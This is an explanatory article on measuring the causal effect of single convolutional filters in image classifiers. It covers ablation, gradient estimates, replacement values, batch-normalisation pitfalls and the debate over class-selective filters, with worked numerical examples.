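# Finding readable visual concepts through the causal effects of single convolutional filters in image classifiers

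## What is a convolutional filter, and what does explaining a prediction through it mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers, called weights, that slide across the picture or the previous layer's output. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled photographs until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. According to the *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, these networks remain central to computer vision alongside vision transformers, a newer design that splits the picture into patches and relates them to one another.

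Training sets the weights, so a finished classifier has no description of what each filter is for. One way to find out is to change a filter's output and see which predictions change. If some do, and a person can recognise the pattern the filter responds to, these two findings together explain part of the network's behaviour in words. For example, the classifier chose "ski resort" partly because a filter that responds to snow raised that class's score. Research papers often call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron.

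### One image through a classifier

A greyscale picture enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Convolution places the filter over the top-left corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The filter then moves one pixel along and the sum starts again. Take a 4×4 image of a bright vertical bar on a dark ground, and a 2×2 filter for vertical edges:

```
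image        filter      result

0 1 1 0      -1 1        2  0 -2
0 1 1 0      -1 1        2  0 -2
0 1 1 0                  2  0 -2
0 1 1 0
```

In the top-left position the sum is (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) = 2. One step to the right, the filter covers four bright pixels and the sum is 0. In the top-right position the sum is −2. The filter fits into three positions across and three down, so the sums form a 3×3 grid, called the filter's feature map. Each number in the grid is an activation. Activations are positive where the picture changes from dark to bright, negative where it changes from bright to dark, and zero where nothing changes. A real layer also adds a learned constant, the bias, to every entry.

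Training can find such a filter without anyone setting its weights by hand. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a 1×2 filter starts with random weights, and training uses only pictures and the output of a hand-made edge detector, with weights 1 and −1, on those pictures. After ten rounds of adjustment, the filter's weights in one version of the exercise are 0.99 and −0.99.

A colour picture has three grids, for red, green and blue, and each first-layer filter has separate weights for each grid. From the second layer onwards, the input is all the feature maps from the previous layer, so each filter can combine the outputs of many earlier ones.

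The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of the example changes from 2, 0, −2 to 2, 0, 0, and the bright-to-dark edge disappears from the map. Without a nonlinear step like this between them, stacked convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and average pooling keeps the mean. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* shows that an isolated response can move by a pixel without changing the pooled map if it stays inside the same window. Many modern networks finish with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to a single number. For the bar, that number is 6/9, or two thirds.

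The last layer turns these numbers into one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose that this tiny network has only the one filter and two classes, "post" and "sky", and that the last layer multiplies the filter's number by 3 for "post" and by −1.5 for "sky". The logits are then 2 and −1. A final formula, the softmax, converts logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

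The network gives "post" a probability of about 95% and "sky" about 5%. Larger networks repeat the same sequence many times, and a filter in an early layer affects the logits only through the layers after it.

### Why late filters respond to larger patterns

The patch of the original picture that can influence one activation is its receptive field. In the bar example it is 2×2 pixels. A second 2×2 layer on top would have a receptive field of 3×3, since each of its activations draws on four neighbouring patches that overlap. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for the width of the field after *L* layers:

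$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here *k* is the width of a layer's window and *s* is its stride, the number of positions that the window moves at each step. A pooling layer with stride 2 doubles the amount that every later layer adds. The effect is easy to follow in VGG-16, a much-studied classifier with 13 convolutional layers in five groups and a pooling layer after each group:

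| Group of layers | Size of each feature map | Receptive field of the group's last filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224×224 | 5×5 pixels |
| 2 | 112×112 | 14×14 |
| 3 | 56×56 | 40×40 |
| 4 | 28×28 | 92×92 |
| 5 | 14×14 | 196×196 |

A filter in the first group sees an area only five pixels wide, so it can respond to an edge or a speck of colour but not to a whole house that extends beyond that area. The receptive field sets an upper limit on the size of the pattern a filter can detect, and *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) bases a method for designing networks on this limit. In practice the limit is smaller, because pixels near the centre of the field have more paths through the layers than pixels at its rim. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the area with real influence fills only a fraction of the full field.

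Late filters can detect patterns that are more complex, not just larger, because they combine feature maps instead of pixels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared the filters of a VGG-16 that classifies 365 kinds of scene with a large set of labelled visual patterns. The number of kinds of whole object that filters matched was highest in the last convolutional layer, and the number of kinds of object part was highest two layers earlier. In *ConceptFlow* (2025), filters in shallow layers spread over many low-level patterns, while those in the last layer concentrated on patterns specific to a class. *FaCT* (2025) extracts patterns from DenseNet-121, another convolutional classifier. The early ones include red dots, curves and tiles, and the late ones include baby faces, shorelines and ping-pong balls. The trend has exceptions,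 since the late patterns also include a plain red surface.

Even the first layer of a vision transformer can draw on the whole picture, so the design does not restrict early layers to small, simple patterns. Yet in *From Colors to Classes* (2025), the early layers of these networks still responded mostly to colours and textures, and the late ones to objects and places. The growing receptive field of convolutional networks therefore cannot fully explain this progression. The training task seems to matter too. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) measured how strongly each layer groups pictures by edge density, colour warmth and texture. This grouping weakened in the later layers of networks trained as classifiers on labelled pictures, including the convolutional ConvNeXt, but stayed strong until late in two networks trained without class labels.

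### What activates a filter, and what the filter does

The discussion so far covers the path from the picture to the filter, which determines which inputs activate the filter. The activation's effect on the prediction depends on a different part of the network, the path from the filter to the logits. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience for this distinction. A unit's receptive field, in the broad sense, is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output.

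A filter can respond to a pattern without affecting the prediction. In the tiny network with the bar, changing the last layer's weights from 3 and −1.5 to zero removes the filter's influence on both classes but leaves its feature map the same for every picture. Anyone who studied its activations would still correctly conclude that it responds to dark-to-bright edges.

The same can happen with a more interesting pattern, such as snow. A hypothetical filter in a scene classifier might be strongly active on ski slopes, snowed-in cabins and frozen car parks, and on hardly anything else. "Snow" would be an excellent description of what activates it. But if the later layers gave its feature map almost no weight, switching the filter off might only lower the "ski resort" logit from 9.1 to 9.0 and leave the other classes unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the filter's activations would wrongly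 report that the classifier uses it to recognise ski resorts.

A strongly active filter can also lower a class's score, because the later weights can be negative even though activations after ReLU cannot, as with "sky" in the example. Melander and colleagues make this point, and they estimated each filter's contribution to the top logit on 50,000 photographs for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier. At every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer filters than the activations were, which suggests that many filters are active on a typical image but have little effect on the answer. They estimated the contributions from the slope of the output with respect to each activation, not by switching filters off one at a time, though the same paper also includes removal experiments.

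### Intervention and correlation

Collecting the photographs that activate a filter most shows only what the filter's activity correlates with. The invented snow filter would be active on nearly every photograph that the classifier labels "ski resort". This correlation could arise even if the filter had no effect on the label, because snow activates the filter and also raises the "ski resort" logit through other filters. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of strongly activating examples in general, and add that people tend to read their own ideas into them.

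An intervention sets the filter's output to a chosen value while the rest of the network runs unchanged. The photograph and everything computed before the filter stay the same, so any difference in the network's output must come from the change to the filter. An ablation is an intervention that removes the filter's information, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average. The filter effect is the resulting change in a logit, a probability or the accuracy. In the original version of the tiny network, zeroing the filter brings both logits to 0 and lowers the probability of "post" from 95% to 50%. The effect on the "post" logit is −2.

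Bau and colleagues performed ablations of this kind on their scene classifier by setting a filter's output to zero without retraining the network. A retrained network can often compensate for lost filters, so the experiment would then have measured what the network could learn to do without them. The four filters in the last convolutional layer whose individual removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. With these four of the layer's 512 filters removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would score 50%. So this network's snow filter, unlike the invented one, does contribute to the decision, although the size of its contribution is unknown because the four filters were removed together.

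Interventions can also raise an output. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) amplified the activations of eight filters associated with a target class, in a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The prediction switched to the target in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% when eight random filters were amplified. The random filters are an essential control because any large enough disturbance might change a prediction. Amplification shows what the filters can do, but showing that the network depends on them requires an ablation on ordinary photographs. A third option is to copy an activation from one run of the network into another. In a transformer example from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), copying the output of any one of three early modules raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit and restored that prediction.

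### Concepts and readable explanations

A filter's effect alone doesn't tell a person what in the photograph mattered. For example, "Zeroing filter 217 lowers the 'ski resort' logit by 1.3" may be true, but it identifies the filter only by its index. A description alone has the same weakness as the description of the invented snow filter. A readable explanation therefore needs both the effect and a description. Sharkey and colleagues make the same recommendation for network components generally, saying that a description can give the cause of a component's activation or its consequences, and preferably both.

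The description names a concept, meaning a visual pattern that people can recognise and name, such as snow, stripes or a wheel. *FICNN* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023), a survey of methods for interpreting convolutional networks, similarly defines a concept as an idea associated with properties that are meaningful to humans. A concept need not be an object. Many of the patterns in *FaCT* are surfaces, colours or backgrounds, and several classes share them. Training does not push filters to respond to patterns that people can recognise, so some filters with large effects may respond to patterns nobody has a word for.

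Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also separate two tasks that other writers often treat as one. Interpreting a model means finding out what it has learned in general, and explaining a prediction means justifying one output for one input. Filter effects can be used for both. A filter's average effect over all the photographs of a class shows what the classifier generally relies on for that class. Its effect on a single photograph may be quite different, for instance if the photograph shows the ski resort in summer.

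Such explanations are useful in practice because a classifier can be right for bad reasons. Sharkey and colleagues recall image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, want to find the components behind such spurious cues before a classifier is used in medicine or driving. They argue that we need to know how a network uses a concept, not only that it has learned it. Filters can also help to diagnose errors. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that their classifier labelled it "bedroom". The alteration had weakened the responses of the filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of filters for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Using filters to repair a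 classifier is a more distant hope. An engineer who traces a spurious cue to a filter could try switching the filter off, but this helps only if the filter affects the prediction and the classifier does not need it for something legitimate.

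## How is one filter's effect on a prediction measured?

To measure a filter effect, a researcher runs the same photograph through the network twice, once normally and once with an intervention on the filter, and subtracts one output from the other. Let $A_k$ be the feature map of filter *k*, and $z_c(x)$ the logit of class *c* for photograph *x*. If the intervention puts *v* in place of the feature map, the effect on the logit is

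$$\Delta z_c(x) = z_c(x \mid A_k \leftarrow v) - z_c(x)$$

The effect on the probability has the same form, with *p* instead of *z*. When *v* is zero, a negative result means the filter supported the class. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so a supporting filter gets a positive score.

To measure the effect on a whole class, the researcher averages these differences over all photographs of the class, or counts correct answers. If a network recognises 80 of 100 ski resorts normally and 68 with the filter ablated, the class accuracy drop is 12 percentage points. The effect on the dataset is the same calculation over every photograph, and it can hide a large effect on one class. In a classifier with 365 equally common classes, a drop of 12 points in one class and none elsewhere lowers the overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), a method for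 dividing credit among filters, can use any score of the whole network in place of accuracy, such as the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise, or the gap in performance between groups of people.

### The case with an exact formula

In one common design, the effect on a logit needs no second run. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied networks in which only global average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last feature maps. If $F_j$ is the average of feature map *j*, and $w_{cj}$ is the weight that connects it to class *c*, the logit is

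$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj} F_j$$

where $b_c$ is a bias. Now replace $F_k$ with a value *v*. The bias and the terms for all other filters stay the same, so they cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\Delta z_c = w_{ck}\,(v - F_k)$$

For *v* = 0, this is $-w_{ck}F_k$, the negative of the weight times the pooled activation. For the bright bar and the "post" logit, this gives −3 × 2/3 = −2, as before.

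An invented example with three filters and two classes shows what happens to the probabilities. Suppose that the filters respond to snow, trees and water. On one photograph their pooled activations are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The weights for "ski resort" are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0, those for "forest" are −0.5, 2.0 and 0.2, and the biases are zero. Then

$$z_{ski} = 3.0 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 3.0 \qquad z_{forest} = -1.0 + 2.0 + 0.1 = 1.1$$

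With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Here it is 1.9, and the probability of "ski resort" is 1/(1 + e^−1.9) = 0.870. Zeroing each filter in turn gives:

| Filter set to zero | Change in "ski resort" logit | Change in "forest" logit | New probability of "ski resort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | −3.0 | +1.0 | 0.109 |
| Trees | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.968 |
| Water | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.924 |

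Without the snow filter, the network's prediction changes to "forest". The tree filter adds 0.5 to the "ski resort" logit, but removing it raises the probability of "ski resort" because it adds four times as much to the "forest" logit. Both measures are valid, but the logit shows only what the filter contributes to one class's score, while the probability also reflects its effect on the other classes. A claim that a filter "supports" a class should therefore state which measure it uses.

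### Earlier layers and the gradient estimate

The formula works because only an average and a weighted sum separate the last feature maps from the logits. An earlier filter's output passes through further convolutions and ReLUs, so its effect also depends on the activations of other filters. For example, suppose a later filter outputs ReLU(*a* + *b* − 2), where *a* and *b* are the activations of two earlier filters, and *a* is 3. If *b* is also 3, the output is 4, and zeroing *a* lowers it by 3. If *b* is 0, the output is 1, and zeroing *a* lowers it by only 1, since a ReLU's output can't go below zero. A real early filter feeds hundreds of such sums over many layers. In VGG-16, even the last convolutional layer has no exact formula, because additional layers with ReLUs stand between it and the logits.

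The dependable method is to run the network again for every filter. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) count 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, so a complete survey needs 4,224 passes over the dataset. They wanted to find filters that a smaller, faster network could do without, and they looked for an estimate that needed less computation.

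Their estimate uses gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes slightly. The procedure that trains networks, backpropagation, can compute this rate for every activation in one backward pass. Multiplying it by the size of the intended change gives a first-order estimate. For zeroing a whole feature map, the products add up over all positions *i*, *j*:

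$$\Delta z_c \approx -\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{k,ij}}\, A_{k,ij}$$

Molchanov and colleagues applied this to the loss instead of a logit, averaged over positions instead of summing, and ranked filters by the absolute value of the result. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same formula for a single activation. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced a related technique in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It averages the gradients over the feature map to get one weight per filter and class, which they describe as a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. In the pooled, linear design, this weight is proportional to the last layer's weight, and the first-order estimate of the logit effect is exact.

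Elsewhere, the estimate treats a curve as a straight line. In the ReLU example with *b* = 0, the slope at *a* = 3 is 1, so the estimated fall is 3, but the true fall is 1. The softmax causes a similar error. For the snow filter, the slope of the "ski resort" probability is about 0.226 per unit of activation, so zeroing the filter should lower the probability by an estimated 0.453, to 0.417. The true probability after zeroing is 0.109. For a smaller step, from 2.0 down to 1.5, the estimated probability is 0.757 and the true one is 0.711. The estimate omits a term, half the second derivative times the square of the activation, that generally grows quickly with the size of the step. Molchanov and colleagues neglected this term because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLUs tend to keep it small.

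They also tested how much the neglect matters. On a VGG-16 adapted to recognise 200 bird species, they removed each feature map in turn, recorded the true change in loss, and compared the resulting ranking with the gradient-based one. Within a layer, the average rank correlation was 0.73 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), ranging from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. Across the whole network it was 0.14, but rose to 0.73 when they rescaled the scores within each layer. On AlexNet, an older classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, the within-layer average was 0.58. Ranking AlexNet's filters by their average activation gave only 0.09. Gradients are therefore useful for finding candidates among thousands of filters, but measuring the size of an individual effect still requires a real intervention.

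### Zero, the mean or another photograph's activation

An ablation also needs a replacement value, and the choice can change the result. If the snow filter's average over many photographs is 1.5, replacing 2.0 with that average lowers the "ski resort" logit to 2.25 and raises the "forest" logit to 1.35. The probability of "ski resort" falls from 0.870 to 0.711. The network still answers "ski resort", so its accuracy does not change, whereas zeroing the filter on the same photograph produced a wrong answer.

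The two ablations give different results because they remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, splits a component's output into its average over a reference set and the deviation from that average on the current input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the deviation. In the example, the activation of 2.0 consists of an average of 1.5 and a deviation of 0.5. Zeroing lowers the "ski resort" logit by 3.0. Of that, 2.25 comes from the average level, which contributes the same amount to every photograph, and only 0.75 comes from the extra snow in this one. The 0.75 is arguably the better measure of why this photograph got this label.

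In the pooled, linear case, the effects of mean replacement on a logit add up to exactly zero over the reference set, because photographs where the filter's activation is above average cancel those where it is below. The average logit effect over the whole dataset is therefore useless, and a researcher needs class averages, absolute values or accuracy instead.

Resampled replacement swaps the filter's activation for the one it had on another, randomly chosen photograph. Suppose the snow filter's activation was 0.3 on a beach and 2.7 on a glacier. Inserting these values gives "ski resort" probabilities of 0.182 and 0.964, which average 0.573. This is well below the 0.711 from mean replacement, even though 0.3 and 2.7 average 1.5, the same value that mean replacement inserted. The probability is not a linear function of the activation, so averaging before the network runs and averaging afterwards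 give different results. Because the result depends heavily on which photograph is drawn, the researcher has to repeat the procedure with many photographs.

Resampling also changes activations more than mean replacement does. If the original and resampled activations vary independently with the same variance, their difference has twice that variance, so the typical change is √2 times as large as with mean replacement. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) saw the effect of these larger changes when they ablated whole blocks, not single filters, in an image classifier that combines convolutional layers with other kinds of blocks. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean replacement in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none, although both methods ranked the blocks in almost the same order.

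A fourth option, optimal ablation, uses the constant that reduces the network's performance least, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. The paper argues against using zero because it is arbitrary and may not be a neutral state for a component.

Studies of convolutional filters differ on whether to replace a filter's output with zero or with its mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. Replacing the maps with their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero in all their other experiments. Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean because it stops information from flowing through the filter but preserves the average signal that the layer passes on. In the example, zeroing a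 filter with an average of 1.5 shifts every later sum that includes it, on every photograph, even those without snow.

ReLU may explain the result that Morcos and colleagues found. After a ReLU, a filter that responds to a rare pattern has an activation of exactly zero at most positions of most photographs, so zero is its most common value. Its mean map, which is weakly active everywhere, may match no photograph. For a filter that is active nearly everywhere, the mean is closer to normal than zero is. If this is right, neither zero nor the mean is the best replacement value for every filter in a network. The terms can also mislead. Ghorbani and Zou write that they "zero out" filters when they set them to their means, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists Ghorbani and Zou's method under zero ablation.

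Studies of language models show when the choice of replacement value matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from zero and mean ablation in seven models. In five of them, the average activations were close to zero, and the two measures correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so any filter that is often active has an average well above zero. Convolutional classifiers therefore probably resemble GPT-2 more than those five models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well single ablations in the small version of GPT-2 identify backup components, which take over when another component fails. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean. In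 preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean replacement often barely distinguished between groups of components, and the paper uses zero instead. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the network needs the component in some form.

### Activations that the network never normally produces

All these replacements can put the network into a state that no photograph would cause. A value outside the filter's usual range can obviously do this, but so can an ordinary value if it would not occur alongside the other filters' current values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a two-filter example. Suppose the activations of the two filters are plotted against each other, and all natural photographs fall within a circle of radius *r*. One photograph lies at the circle's right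 edge and another at its top. A patch that combines the horizontal value of the first with the vertical value of the second lands outside the circle, at a distance of √2·*r* from its centre. The same can happen with nearly any shape except a rectangular box aligned with the axes, where each filter can take any of its values whatever the others do. Resampling one filter therefore does not fully prevent the problem, even though each inserted value is real.

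Some of these departures are harmless, because moving the activations in that direction doesn't change what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call others "pernicious", because they activate pathways that are silent in normal use. Suppose a later filter computes ReLU(*b* − *a*), and *a* is at least as large as *b* on every real photograph. The later filter then always outputs zero and plays no part in normal predictions. If a researcher sets *a* to zero, however, it outputs *b*. The measured effect of filter *a* then includes the contribution of a pathway that the intervention switched on.

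Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produce activations that differ from natural ones, though they stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods' conclusions. Distinguishing harmful differences from harmless ones is harder than detecting them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

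Kousar and Zia tested how much damage any change of the same size would do at the same place. For each block, they took the change that mean replacement makes and shuffled it among the block's channels, so that it kept its size but lost its relation to what the block had computed. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three versions they tested, mean replacement and the shuffled changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 percentage points. Most of the damage there seems to reflect how sensitive the network is at that point rather than what the block contributes. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, mean replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes did. In its first layer, however, the shuffled change did more damage, lowering accuracy by 10.1 points compared with 1.4 for mean replacement.

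The conclusions also depended on the output measure. Removing one of MambaVision-T's last blocks lowered accuracy more than the shuffled change did, but lowered the log-probability of the correct class less. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, while log-probability also changes with general shifts in confidence. Kousar and Zia added the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 logits, which stays the same if every logit grows or shrinks in proportion.

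### Why zero weights may not give a zero output

A researcher can also try to switch a filter off by setting its weights and bias to zero. The convolution then outputs zero everywhere, but in many networks the next step is batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output. If *u* is the output of the convolution, batch normalisation computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{u - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

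Here *μ* and *σ²* are the mean and variance of the filter's output, *γ* and *β* are learned numbers, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) explains, the network keeps running averages of *μ* and *σ²* during training and uses these stored values afterwards. They still describe the filter as it was before the edit. With *u* = 0, the result is

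$$y = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) calls this constant the effective bias of batch normalisation. Suppose that for the snow filter *γ* is 1, *β* is 0.2, *μ* is −0.6 and the square root is 0.5. The filter that was supposed to be off now outputs 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 at every position of every photograph. In the ski example, the probability of "ski resort" would be 0.668 instead of the correct 0.109, so a researcher who believed the filter was at zero would badly underestimate its effect. If *μ* were +0.6 instead, the constant would be −1.0, the ReLU would turn it into zero, and the mistake would do no harm. The error therefore affects only some filters, which makes it easy to miss.

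Setting only *γ* to zero is not zero ablation either, because *β* remains and the filter's output becomes a constant. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) does this deliberately, as a sensible way to shrink a network. The next convolution turns a constant feature map into another constant, except near the borders, where many networks pad the map with extra values. An engineer can therefore delete the filter and fold its constant into the next layer.

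The safe procedure is to leave the weights alone and set the filter's output to a fixed value after batch normalisation and ReLU. For this kind of measurement, Morcos and colleagues ablated only activations, and most of their convolutional networks used batch normalisation. The problem does not arise in AlexNet or the original VGG-16 because they don't use batch normalisation.

### Why retraining answers a different question

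The measurements described so far keep the rest of the network fixed, as Bau and colleagues did with their scene classifier. In pruning, engineers usually train the network further after removing filters, which can recover much of the lost accuracy. Molchanov and colleagues cut a VGG-16 for ImageNet down to 66% of its feature maps. The correct label was then among its five highest-scoring classes for 83% of photographs, compared with 89.3% for the full network. Five more passes through the training data raised the pruned network's figure to 87%. With 52% of the feature maps left, further training raised the figure from 77.8% to 84.5%.

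Such a recovery does not rule out that the original network used the missing filters. After a snow filter is removed, for example, another filter might learn to respond to snow.

### Two formal versions

In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, so that they could intervene on it instead of retraining the network for each filter. The surrogate is a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes. Each filter is a variable, and its direct causes are all the filters in the previous layer.

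To build the surrogate, they reduced each feature map to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared activations, which is zero only if the whole map is zero. They then fitted a regression for each filter that predicts its number from the previous layer's numbers. They included runs with a random 10% of a layer's filters zeroed in the data for the fit, so that the equations would also reflect interventions. To estimate a filter's importance, they set its variable to zero, written do(*X* = 0) in causal inference, used the equations to compute everything downstream, and recorded the fall in the surrogate's accuracy over the dataset.

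As a check, they compared the surrogate's accuracy with that of the real network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

| Network | Accuracy of the surrogate | Accuracy of the real network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 90.2% | 91% |
| LeNet-5 | 83.0% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 72.7% | 92.4% |

Only the figures for VGG-19 are close, though Narendra and colleagues call these results satisfactory. The surrogate of ResNet-32 loses almost 20 points. The surrogate of LeNet-5 is more accurate than the network it is supposed to imitate, which is also a failure because a faithful copy would make the same mistakes. It must be right on at least 12.4% of the pictures where the real network is wrong. Narendra and colleagues also tried a version that kept only one bit per filter. Its best equations predicted the bits correctly 98.7% of the time on average, yet the complete surrogate classified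 worse than chance.

Zeroing a filter could have different effects in the two models even if they were equally accurate. Reducing a feature map to one number discards the pattern's position, which later filters may depend on. The surrogate also isn't needed to avoid retraining, because fixing a filter's output in the real network doesn't require any.

Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, measures effects on the network itself, one photograph at a time. If *P* is the probability of the predicted class and *P′* its probability after the removal of a filter, the filter's counterfactual information is

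$$CI = P - P'$$

Debbi calls a filter causal for the prediction if this number is above zero, and non-causal if it is zero or negative. A negative value means the filter was helping another class. In the ski example, the snow filter has a value of 0.761 and is causal. The tree filter, at −0.098, counts as non-causal, even though it adds to the "ski resort" logit and removing it clearly changes the prediction.

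Debbi computed these values for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to detect adversarial examples, pictures with small, deliberate alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The method compares a picture's list of filter effects with that of a prototype, the picture that the network assigns to the same class with the most confidence. On CIFAR-10, the two lists had a correlation of at least 0.5 for 8,986 of 10,000 unaltered pictures. For altered pictures, the number was between 1,157 and 3,026, depending on the attack. The pattern of effects across filters thus contains information about how the network reached its answer, even when the answer looks normal.

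One result also shows a weakness of using probabilities. On ImageNet pictures altered by one attack method, every filter had zero effect, which Debbi interprets as a complete absence of causal features. Saturation could produce the same result. If the top logit leads by 20 and a filter contributes 4 of that lead, removing the filter leaves the probability at 1.0000 to four decimal places, even though the logit changes by more than it did for the snow filter. Measuring the logits for the same pictures would show which explanation is correct.

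## Do single filters matter to a classifier's predictions?

Removing a single filter from a large image classifier usually lowers its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. In 2018 two groups drew apparently opposite conclusions from such experiments. One reported that filters which respond mainly to one class matter no more than other filters, and might even do harm. The other found that removing such a filter can make the classifier much worse at recognizing a few classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. Most experiments in this dispute used AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNets, which date from 2012 to 2015, and later work has repeated only parts of the results on newer networks.

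### Class selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues asked why some networks perform well on new pictures while others only memorise the training set. They shuffled some of the training labels, which a network can learn only by memorising, and then zeroed growing numbers of filters. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks they trained on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Networks that perform well on new pictures thus seemed to depend little on any single filter, which cast doubt on the common practice of explaining a network through filters that respond to one class.

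To test that practice directly, they needed a number for how strongly a filter prefers one class. They averaged each filter's activation over the whole feature map and over all test pictures of a class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean activation across all other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

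A filter's selectivity is 0 if it is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one. For example, a snow filter with an average activation of 2.4 on ski resorts and 0.3 on everything else has a selectivity of (2.4 − 0.3)/(2.4 + 0.3), or 0.78.

They then zeroed filters one at a time and compared each filter's selectivity with the resulting rise in test loss. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. A small network without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits, had a correlation of only 0.095.

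Depth could explain part of the negative correlation. In these networks, selectivity rose from layer to layer, while ablations did less damage in late layers than in early ones. Pooling all layers would then produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. So Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer. Nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later ones. Results were similar for mutual information, which also captures a filter's information about several classes. They concluded that highly selective filters may harm a network, and that methods that rely on studying such filters "may be misleading".

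They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow or wheels, and the two can differ greatly. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A filter for eyes might be equally active on all six kinds of animal and inactive on vehicles. Its mean activity over the nine classes other than the highest would be 5/9 of its activity on the highest, so its selectivity would be only 0.29, although a person could name its concept at once.

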